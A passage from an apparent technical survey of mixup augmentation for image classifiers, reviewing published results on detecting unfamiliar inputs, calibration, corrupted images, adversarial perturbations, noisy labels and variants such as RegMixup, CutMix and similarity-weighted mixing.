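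An extreme temperature doesn't readily explain the figure of 0.562 either. When $T$ is very large, the confidence is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\Bigr),$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit, so the order depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average. In the same benchmark, the top logit alone detected unfamiliar images about as well as confidence did, or better. The low figures for temperature scaling therefore probably come from something particular to the STL-10 experiment, and they are poor evidence that mixup detects unfamiliar inputs better than temperature scaling does.

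### Uncertainty on every input

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *RegMixup*. They argue that mixup makes a network uncertain about both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

To examine this, they trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and picked 1,000 pairs of images from different classes. They blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced weights and measured the entropy of the network's output on every blend. The entropy was low at all weights after ordinary training and higher at almost all of them after mixup, including those close to 0 and 1, where the blend is nearly an ordinary photograph.

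Their explanation is that a mixup network never sees an unmixed image, so it learns to give softened probabilities to everything. This is overstated for weak mixing. They report that α is usually about 0.2 when chosen for accuracy, and at that strength many mixtures are effectively unmixed. However, the measured rise in entropy doesn't depend on this explanation.

Their remedy, RegMixup, adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

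$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_i),\, y_i\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\bigr),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $x_i$ an unmixed image with its one-hot label $y_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ a mixture with its mixed label $\tilde{y}_i$. Pinto and colleagues set η to 1, which gives both terms equal weight, and found that performance varied little with η.

The first term trains the network to be confident about unmixed photographs, so the second can use much stronger mixing. Pinto and colleagues chose an α of 10 or 20 by tuning on held-out images. At α = 10, the mixing weight has a standard deviation of only 0.11 around one half, so most mixtures are nearly even blends with nearly even labels. These blends don't look like real photographs, and Pinto and colleagues regard them as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. When they blended two CIFAR-10 images in varying proportions,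 the RegMixup network's entropy was low when the blend was almost entirely one image and high for all the blends in between.

They used the entropy of the output as the score for detection. The wide ResNet gave these results, each averaged over five runs:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, mixup | AUROC, RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.886 | 0.832 | 0.896 |
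| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.797 | 0.787 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.831 |

Mixup lowered the AUROC in all six cases, and RegMixup raised it above ordinary training in all six. The pattern was the same with a ResNet-50, except that mixup gave a tiny gain in one case. On ImageNet the differences were small, and all the networks were poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Their AUROCs on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult unfamiliar photographs, were 0.560 with ordinary training, 0.555 with mixup and 0.571 with RegMixup.

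RegMixup was also more accurate than mixup on ordinary test images, at 97.5% against 97.0% for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. It takes longer to train because the network has to process both the original images and the mixtures. Training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

Another group, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), found the same harm on the CIFAR datasets in *PixMix*. Mixup lowered the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.919 to 0.882 with CIFAR-10 and from 0.777 to 0.717 with CIFAR-100. But it also made confidence match accuracy better, cutting their measure of calibration error from 22.7% to 12.1% with CIFAR-10 and from 31.2% to 13.0% with CIFAR-100.

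It isn't clear why the STL-10 network improved while the CIFAR networks got worse. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth as many as either CIFAR dataset, so ordinary training may have left more room for improvement. Thulasidasan and colleagues' largest gain was also on Gaussian noise, which the comparison in the table above doesn't include.

### The effect depends on the detector

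Besides confidence and entropy, detectors can score how familiar an input is by using the raw logits or by comparing the network's internal features with those of training images. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, ranked data augmentation as the most effective type of method overall. Its examples were PixMix, which blends training images with fractals, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels according to area.

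More recent tests on ImageNet favor neither mixup nor CutMix. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained, with 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Besides the AUROC, they report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). This sets the threshold so that the detector is right about 95% of one group, familiar or unfamiliar, and gives the share of the other group that it gets wrong. The FPR95 below is an average over all detectors and all sets of unfamiliar images:

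| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2% | 3.6% | 42.1% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 2.9% | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 (mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and more) | 80.9% | 41.3% | 62.9% |

In these five networks, detection gets worse as accuracy rises. RegMixup avoids most of mixup's harm but doesn't beat ordinary training here, although it did in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. The networks are existing checkpoints, one per training recipe, so they may differ in training length and other details besides the named method.

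Krumpl and colleagues trace the harm to the logits and features. Mixup squeezes the top logits into a narrower range, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Using the top logit to separate ImageNet images from iNaturalist photographs gave an FPR95 of 30.6% with ordinary training and 57.7% with mixup. For ReAct, a detector that clips unusually strong features, the FPR95 rose from 16.8% to 40.5%. Mixup did less harm to detectors that rely on distances between features, or on statistics of features from several layers.

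For most of the other networks, detectors separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar images better than from misclassified ones, by about 0.10 in AUROC. For the mixup and CutMix networks, the two AUROCs were nearly equal. This fits the earlier finding that mixup makes scores worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. If scores differ little between right and wrong predictions, they separate both from unfamiliar images about equally well.

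*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (May 2026) also found that the harm varies with the detector. Adding mixup lowered the AUROC of plain confidence by 0.036 and that of the energy score, which is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits, by 0.153. This is likely because the energy score depends on how large the logits are, while confidence depends only on the differences between them. Mixup raised the AUROC of the paper's own detector, which represents outputs on a unit sphere, by 0.064. The paper argues that interpolation suits this geometry, but the result needs confirmation by a group with no stake in the method.

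RegMixup's benefit also depends on the detector. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested it on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On the harder unfamiliar images, RegMixup raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 0.833 to 0.841, but lowered that of ASH, a detector that prunes weak features and rescales the rest, from 0.824 to 0.794.

Low calibration error is a poor guide to how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. Across all the networks and detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was only −0.17, and adversarially trained networks accounted for almost all of that correlation. Anyone who wants to use a mixup network to recognize unfamiliar inputs therefore has to test the detector on that network.

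### Mixing training images with outliers

If the problem is that mixtures never leave the convex hull of the training images, one remedy is to mix in images from outside the training set. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) replaces some partner images with these outliers, whose labels give every class the same probability. With ten classes, a mixture of 70% cat and 30% outlier has a label of 0.73 for "cat" and 0.03 for each other class. This trains the network to be less certain as the cat's share of the mixture shrinks. The paper reports that combining outliers with mixup gave the highest accuracy in its comparison, but that experiment did not test detection of unfamiliar inputs.

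A method called MixOE uses the same idea for detection. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about whole, unmixed outliers. The outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the test sets:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, harder images | CIFAR-10, easier images | CIFAR-100, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 |
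| MixOE | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.810 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 |

Mixing training images with outliers raised AUROC a little, but training the network on whole outliers raised it much more. A plausible reason is that a blended outlier still contains part of a familiar image, while the unfamiliar test images do not.

For PixMix, which needs no photographs of outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, patterns that strongly activate a network's neurons. They blend each training image up to four times, by addition or multiplication, with either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the image itself. The label stays one-hot because a fractal belongs to no class.

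On CIFAR-10, PixMix raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.970, close to Outlier Exposure's 0.984. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 0.777 to 0.893, compared with 0.903 for Outlier Exposure. A network can therefore learn to recognize unfamiliar images without softened labels. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues found that the AUROC of plain confidence rose from 0.760 to 0.769 on the harder images and from 0.852 to 0.856 on the easier ones.

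### Accuracy on corrupted images

Mixup does better when the classes stay the same and only the appearance of the images changes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the usual test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. For ImageNet, Pinto and colleagues used artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches, as well as the ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A sets described earlier:

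| Network | Test images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixup | Accuracy, RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10-C | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100-C | 52.5% | 57.0% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C | 75.2% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100-C | 50.6% | 54.0% | 57.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 36.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Sketch | 24.7% | 26.3% | 27.0% |
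| ResNet-50 | ImageNetV2 | 64.5% | 64.6% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Mixup raised the wide ResNet's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.9 on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the general improvement in accuracy accounts for only a small part of the gain on corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that mixup lowered the error from 26.4% to 21.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 50.0% to 48.0% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

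Methods designed for corruption do far better on these tests. With AugMix, the wide ResNet reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 68.2% on CIFAR-100-C. But on CIFAR-10.2, a set of newly collected photographs, AugMix reached 85.9%, below mixup's 86.6% and RegMixup's 88.1%. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix's alterations prepare a network specifically for artificial corruptions.

### Calibration on corrupted images

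A network can classify more corrupted images correctly and still misjudge its chances of being right, so calibration needs a separate measurement. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives both for an 18-layer ResNet:

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary → mixup | ECE, ordinary → mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% → 95.6% | 3.3% → 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 75.5% → 79.3% | 17.6% → 12.4% |
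| CIFAR-100-C | 49.4% → 53.3% | 27.0% → 11.6% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup made calibration much worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones. Low confidence can explain both changes, as it did in Carratino and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. The mixup network misclassified only 4.4% of the clean images, so most of its 14.0% ECE on them must come from underconfidence.

Whether mixup improves calibration in use therefore depends on how often images are corrupted. Mixup raises the ECE by 10.7 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images and lowers it by 5.1 on corrupted ones. In a simple average weighted by how common each kind of image is, mixup has the lower error only when more than about two thirds of the images are corrupted. Weaker mixing would probably change this threshold. It would not necessarily reduce accuracy on corrupted images, since that accuracy did not rise steadily with mixing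 strength in the paper's tests. The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling of the ordinary network, which would lower its confidence on corrupted images too.

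## Adversarial perturbations and wrong labels

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, hardly visible to a person, that an attacker computes to make a particular network's prediction wrong. Blur and noise, by contrast, don't depend on the network. In an adversarial attack, each pixel value may change by at most a fixed amount ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

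Such small changes work because their effects add up. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. Suppose the gap between two logits changes at an average rate of 0.05 per unit of each value. Shifting every value by 0.031 in the direction that shrinks the gap then reduces it by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or about 4.8. With two classes, that is enough to overturn a prediction made with confidence 0.99.

### One-step and iterated attacks

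An attacker with access to the network can compute how the loss changes with each pixel. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, uses this gradient once and spends the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\bigr).$$

If the loss were linear in the pixels, no change within the budget would raise it more than a single-step attack does. An iterated attack, usually projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds the budget. An attacker without access to the network can compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it also works on the target.

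Weak attacks make networks look more robust than they are. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that were supposed to be robust. All but one did worse than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack remains a standard test, according to *RegMix* (2025).

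### Attacks on mixup networks

The original *mixup* paper tested three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two from ordinary training and one from mixup, with a budget of 4 brightness levels. For the transferred attacks, one of the ordinary networks supplied the perturbations for the other two networks. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the true class is not among the five most likely:

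| Attack | Top-1 error, ordinary | Top-1 error, mixup | Top-5 error, ordinary | Top-5 error, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with access | 90.7% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| Ten steps, with access | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| One step, transferred | 57.0% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| Ten steps, transferred | 57.3% | 40.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Mixup helped considerably against the one-step attack. It gave no protection against the ten-step attack, where its top-5 error was higher than that of ordinary training. The gains against transferred attacks are probably overstated, because the perturbations were computed on a network trained in the same way as the ordinary network they were tested on. A fair comparison would also use perturbations computed on a second mixup network.

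Later tests also found that mixup helps much more against one-step attacks than against attacks with many steps. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. Mixup cut the error under a one-step attack from 56.9% to 32.6%, but under a 20-step attack it cut the error only from 100% to 99.3%.

The most recent test used AutoAttack on face classifiers, and mixup did worse than ordinary training. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on each of two face datasets, with and without mixup (α = 2.5). At a tiny perturbation budget of 0.0005, mixup lowered accuracy under attack in all four cases. In two of these cases, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 75.6% for a ResNet-152 and from 94.5% to 85.8% for a DenseNet-121, although mixup had slightly raised the DenseNet's accuracy on unperturbed faces.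 At a budget of 0.0025, accuracy was zero for every mixup network and between 4% and 26% for the ordinary ones.

In the same paper, mixup helped against a different threat, model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs faces from the training data by searching for images that the network confidently assigns to one person. Mixup cut the success rate of one such attack on the ResNet-152 from 85.9% to 10.9%, while label smoothing left it at 86.3%. Nobody had adapted these existing attacks to mixup, so a better attack might recover more.

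### Why smoothness stops only weak attacks

The *mixup* paper attributes the gain to smaller gradients in the directions that lead to other training images, but an attacker can use other directions. In Carratino and colleagues' expansion, the penalty on a slope is proportional to the variance of the mixing noise in that direction. Photographs differ mostly in broad areas of light and color, and much less in fine-grained patterns, so the penalty is weaker in the directions of those patterns.

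Suppose the mixing noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 along some fine pattern, and the logit has a slope of 5 along it. With two classes and α = 1, the penalty is about ½ × 0.109 × 5² × 0.01², or 0.0001, which is too small to do much to flatten the slope. If the pattern uses every pixel equally, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 per pixel can move the input by $0.031\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.7$ along it and change the logit by more than 8.

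Mixup lowers the average loss over randomly paired examples, but an attacker needs only one direction that leads to a misclassification. A one-step attack can miss that direction because it uses only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may change along the way. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient after every step and adjusts its direction.

Some defenses only make the gradient flat or noisy, so attacks fail to find harmful perturbations that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. One warning sign is an iterated attack that does worse than a one-step attack. Mixup networks don't show this sign, since iterated attacks on them nearly always succeed.

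### A bound for small attacks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, proved that mixup limits the damage from sufficiently small perturbations. Take two classes with labels 0 and 1, and let $f$ be the logit and $p$ the predicted probability of class 1. To first order, a perturbation of length η raises the loss by at most

$$\eta\,|p-y|\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert.$$

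Mixup also raises the loss, by moving each image towards others. In Huszár's version of the loss, where every image keeps its own label, the average move is a share $s = \alpha/(2\alpha+1)$ of the way to the partner. This is one third at α = 1 and one seventh at α = 0.2. If the average image is zero and the network has no constant terms, so that $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$, the loss on a correctly classified image rises to first order by

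$$s\,|p-y|\,|f(x)|.$$

The two increases are equal when $\eta = s\,|f(x)|/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. The theorem extends the comparison to second order. If $m$ is the length of the shortest training image, then

$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(x_i, y_i;\,\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i = s\,m\,\bigl|\cos\bigl(\nabla f(x_i),\,x_i\bigr)\bigr|.$$

Here $\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}}$ approximates the mixup loss, and $\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}$ approximates the highest loss on any input within a distance $\eta_i$ of the image. A low mixup loss therefore implies a low loss under attacks of that size, as far as the approximations hold. The theorem requires the logistic loss and a model that classifies every training image correctly. The model must also be linear, or a network built from ReLU or max-pooling layers.

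The guarantee is weaker than it looks because its radius depends on the trained model. For a linear classifier, $|f(x)|/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. At α = 1, the bound covers at most a third of that distance, and a perturbation that small can't change a linear classifier's prediction anyway. If the boundary is close to an image, the protected radius is also small.

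In an experiment with 100 random points, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the lowest cosine after training was 0.06, while several points had cosines above 0.8. At α = 1, these cosines give radii from 2% of $m$ to more than 27%. They expect the result to explain robustness to small, mostly one-step attacks, and leave iterated attacks to future work.

### Mixup as training on moved examples

Mixup also resembles adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed examples that keep their correct labels. *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (Archambault, Mao and colleagues, 2019) defines a version of adversarial training in which each example moves towards another random example instead of in the most harmful direction.

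Huszár's version of the mixup loss already has this form. The mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog counts as a cat that has moved 30% of the way to the dog, with a weight of 0.7, and a dog that has moved 70% of the way to the cat, with a weight of 0.3. Archambault and colleagues prove the equivalence for any loss that is linear in the label and any density $p(\lambda)$ of the mixing weight. The share kept from the original example must then have density

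$$\lambda\,\bigl(p(\lambda) + p(1-\lambda)\bigr).$$

Archambault and colleagues argue that mixup, like adversarial training, keeps the decision boundary from passing too close to the training examples. This may help explain mixup's accuracy, but it is little evidence of resistance to attacks, because mixup moves examples in random directions and much farther than an attacker's budget allows. At α = 1, a quarter of the examples move more than halfway toward the example they are mixed with and still keep their own label.

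### Mixing combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the current network at every training step and trains it on the perturbed images. This makes the network more robust to attack but less accurate on unperturbed images. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it cut a wide ResNet's error under a 20-step attack from 100% to 54.9% but raised its error on unperturbed images from 4.4% to 12.3%.

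Their remedy, interpolated adversarial training, applies mixup twice in each step, once to the unperturbed images and once to the perturbed ones, and averages the two losses:

| Dataset and network | Error without attack, adversarial training → with mixing | Error after 20 steps, adversarial training → with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 12.32% → 6.45% | 54.87% → 54.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.12% → 10.12% | 61.00% → 61.62% |
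| SVHN, wide ResNet | 6.14% → 3.47% | 53.47% → 58.40% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 5.27% → 3.63% | 54.40% → 54.62% |

Mixing recovered much of the lost accuracy. It did not improve robustness to the 20-step attack in any of the four cases, and it lowered the wide ResNet's robustness on SVHN by about 5 points. With mixing, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did better at small budgets and worse at large ones.

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, where accuracy on perturbed test images starts to fall while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that mixup reduces this decline, but that mixup with early stopping does no better than early stopping alone.

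In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) did find a gain in tests with AutoAttack and another strong attack. They averaged the network's weights during training, which works best when robust accuracy doesn't decline. With averaging, mixup improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.91 percentage points over random cropping, and CutMix by 3.06. Without averaging, mixup's best robust accuracy was clearly below that of random cropping. Pasting patches therefore adds more robustness to adversarial training than mixing whole images, which adds little.

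### Mixing the test image

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, proposed to use mixing as a defense when the network makes its predictions. They blend the test image $x$ with $N$ randomly chosen clean images $x_k$ and average the outputs:

$$F_{\text{MI}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F\bigl(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_k\bigr).$$

If $x$ contains a perturbation δ, only λδ remains in each blend, and it acts on a different image from the one the attacker designed δ for. A mixup network should still recognize the test image, because its output changes roughly in proportion to the image's share of the blend.

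The method seemed to work against attackers who did not know about the blending. Blending with partners from classes other than the predicted one raised a mixup network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 200-step attack from 3.1% to 18.3%. For a network trained with interpolated adversarial training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 63.3%, though accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 89.7% to 84.2%. Blending wasn't clearly better than simpler processing of the test image. One earlier method based on image transformations reached 28.3% with the mixup network and 60.3% with the adversarially trained one.

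Pang and colleagues also tested attacks that take the blending into account and still found a benefit, with an accuracy of roughly 57% for the stronger network. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced that to 43.9% with a better attack. The same network without blending had an accuracy of 42.5%, so almost all the robustness in this combination came from adversarial training.

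### Training with wrong labels

Mixup is much more effective against wrong training labels. The *mixup* paper replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and left the test labels correct. It compared a PreAct ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way with versions that used dropout, mixup or both. The table gives the lowest test error reached at any point in training, the test error after 200 epochs, and the final error on training images measured against their random labels:

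| Random labels | Training method | Lowest test error | Final test error | Error on the random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary | 12.7% | 16.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | Dropout | 8.8% | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 8 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 18.8% | 44.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | Dropout | 14.1% | 15.5% | 87.0% |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 32 | 11.3% | 12.7% | 85.7% |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 8, and dropout | 10.9% | 10.9% | 87.9% |
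| 80% | Ordinary | 36.5% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| 80% | Dropout | 30.9% | 35.1% | 86.4% |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 32 | 25.3% | 30.9% | 85.4% |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 8, and dropout | 24.0% | 24.8% | 87.7% |

The last column shows that the ordinary network memorized nearly all the random labels. If a network always predicted the true class, its predictions would differ from about 90% of these labels, because one random label in ten is correct by chance. The mixup networks came close to that rate.

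With half the labels random, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup. Much of this gap comes from training the ordinary network for too long. If each network were stopped at its best point, the errors would be 18.8% and 11.3%, which is a smaller but still large gap. Mixup doesn't entirely prevent memorization, since its error rose from 25.3% to 30.9% late in training when 80% of the labels were random.

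### Why mixtures are hard to memorize

In 200 epochs of ordinary training, a network trains on each mislabelled image 200 times, always with the same wrong label. Mixup blends the image with a different partner almost every time, because 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion possible pairs and 200 epochs contain only 10 million mixtures. At α = 32, nearly all mixing weights lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so both images in a mixture are faint. To fit a wrong label, the network would have to recognize one particular faint image whatever its partner. Learning what cats generally look like, for example, is easier and lowers the loss on every mixture that contains a correctly labelled cat.

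A network that can't memorize individual labels learns their average. If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are random, 55% of cat images are labeled "cat" and 5% have each of the other labels. With 80% random labels, the figures are 28% and 8%. "Cat" is still the most common label in both cases, so the network can predict the right class.

The labels used to train the network in the table suggest that it was severely underconfident, though the experiment didn't measure calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the lowest calibration error at α between 0.2 and 0.4, and even α = 1 often makes a network underconfident when the labels are correct. At α = 32, the label of the true class averages only about 0.6 in Carratino and colleagues' calculation. Assigning random labels to half the images lowers this to about 0.35, yet the network classified 87% of the test images correctly.

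Temperature scaling could correct this only with correctly labelled held-out images. If half the held-out labels were random too, the predictions of a network that is right 87% of the time would match only about 49% of them. The fitted temperature would bring the average confidence close to 49% instead of 87%.

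## Changing what is mixed, with which partner and under which label

Researchers have changed every part of mixup's training step, often to keep its accuracy while avoiding its calibration problems. Many of these changes also make the labels softer or sharper on average, so the expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling is again the better test of whether a variant improves calibration in any other way.

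### Mixing patches, hidden features or word vectors

CutMix, which Yun and colleagues proposed in 2019, pastes a patch from one image onto another and weights their labels by area. A 16 by 16 pixel patch from a dog photograph covers a quarter of a 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR photograph of a cat, so the mixed image is labeled 0.75 "cat" and 0.25 "dog". Every pixel comes from one real photograph, so textures stay realistic. But area is only a rough guide to content, because the label is still 0.25 "dog" when the patch shows only the lawn behind the dog.

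Pasting patches does not by itself fix poor calibration. In Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the CutMix network was nearly as badly calibrated as the mixup network, apparently with no temperature scaling applied to either.

Manifold mixup, from Verma and colleagues, blends the numbers in a hidden layer instead of the pixels and mixes the labels as usual. The idea is that an average of two internal representations is more likely to mean something than an average of two photographs. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared it with plain mixup, without temperature scaling. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE:

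| Dataset and network | Mixup, 200 epochs | Manifold mixup, 200 epochs | Manifold mixup, 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.16%, 0.020 | 95.96%, 0.047 | 97.07%, 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 96.42%, 0.040 | 96.20%, 0.040 | 97.50%, 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.57%, 0.047 | 74.79%, 0.220 | 79.73%, 0.060 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 81.22%, 0.030 | 77.36%, 0.187 | 82.32%, 0.030 |

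The ECE of 0.22 probably reflects underconfidence. At 74.8% accuracy, a model that overconfident would have an average confidence of about 97%, while ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on the same data gave at most 83%. Training ten times as long removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 but made the ResNet-18's calibration worse on CIFAR-10. Manifold mixup thus needs much longer training to match or beat plain mixup's accuracy, and its calibration is no more reliable than plain mixup's.

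In their text experiments, Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed word vectors, starting from the published GloVe set and adjusting them during training. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (two datasets) and sorting questions by type (one dataset). Mixup lowered both the overconfidence error and the ECE on all three datasets, again without temperature scaling. Thulasidasan and colleagues deliberately left out the strongest language models of the time. More recently, Xie and colleagues tested Llama models and found that weak mixup improved calibration but could reduce accuracy.

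### Weights that depend on similarity

When pairs are random and all use the same mixing strength, a cat is as likely to be blended evenly with a truck as with another cat. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* keeps the random partners but makes the mixing strength α depend on how similar the two examples are, so similar examples get nearly even blends and very different ones are barely mixed.

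The reason is that a mixed label becomes less trustworthy as its two examples get further apart. The paper derives a lower bound on the chance that a mixture's label is wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong label}) \;\ge\; \frac{\min(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)}{R}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two classes (how far, on average, one would have to move the inputs of one class to turn them into those of the other) and $R$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. The bound is highest for even mixtures of distant classes. It concerns whole classes, so it supports a rule for individual pairs only loosely.

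In one experiment, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 10,000 blends of CIFAR test images. The further apart the two images were, the less often it predicted either of their classes. In a second experiment, a ResNet-34 trained with mixup on only the closer half or only the more distant half of the pairs in each batch. Mixing the closer pairs gave better calibration. But restricting mixup to fewer than half of the pairs lost the gain in accuracy, so the method mixes every pair and varies only the strength of the mixing.

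For examples $i$ and $j$, it draws the mixing weight from a Beta(α, α) distribution with

$$\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar d_{ij}-1}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\bar d_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the two examples' features in the network, divided by the average over all pairs in the batch. A pair at the average distance gets the strength $\alpha_0$, which is 1 by default. The width σ determines how quickly the strength changes with distance. At σ = 0.25, which worked on all the datasets tested, the formula gives:

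| Squared distance, relative to average | Mixing strength α | Average share of the heavier example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

To save computation, the method draws one uniform random number for the whole batch and converts it to a mixing weight for each pair, using the inverse cumulative distribution function of that pair's Beta distribution. A draw of 0.2 becomes a weight of 0.37 for a pair with α = 5, stays at 0.2 for α = 1, and becomes 0.008 for α = 0.2.

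A trained network places images of the same class close together, so the formula treats pairs within a class very differently from pairs between classes. Suppose that there are ten equally common classes, that all features of a class coincide, and that different classes are equally far apart. One pair in ten then comes from a single class. Its distance is zero and its strength is about 3,000, so the method blends the two images evenly and the label stays one-hot. Every other pair is at 1.11 times the average distance and gets a strength of 0.41, which amounts to moderate mixup. With 100 classes, the strength between classes would be 0.92, close to mixup at α = 1, unless some classes were nearer to each other than others.

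The comparison on a ResNet-101 gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | Manifold mixup | Similarity-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 4.30% → 0.58% | 2.20% → 1.47% | 2.13% → 1.57% | 2.20% → 0.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 74.3% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
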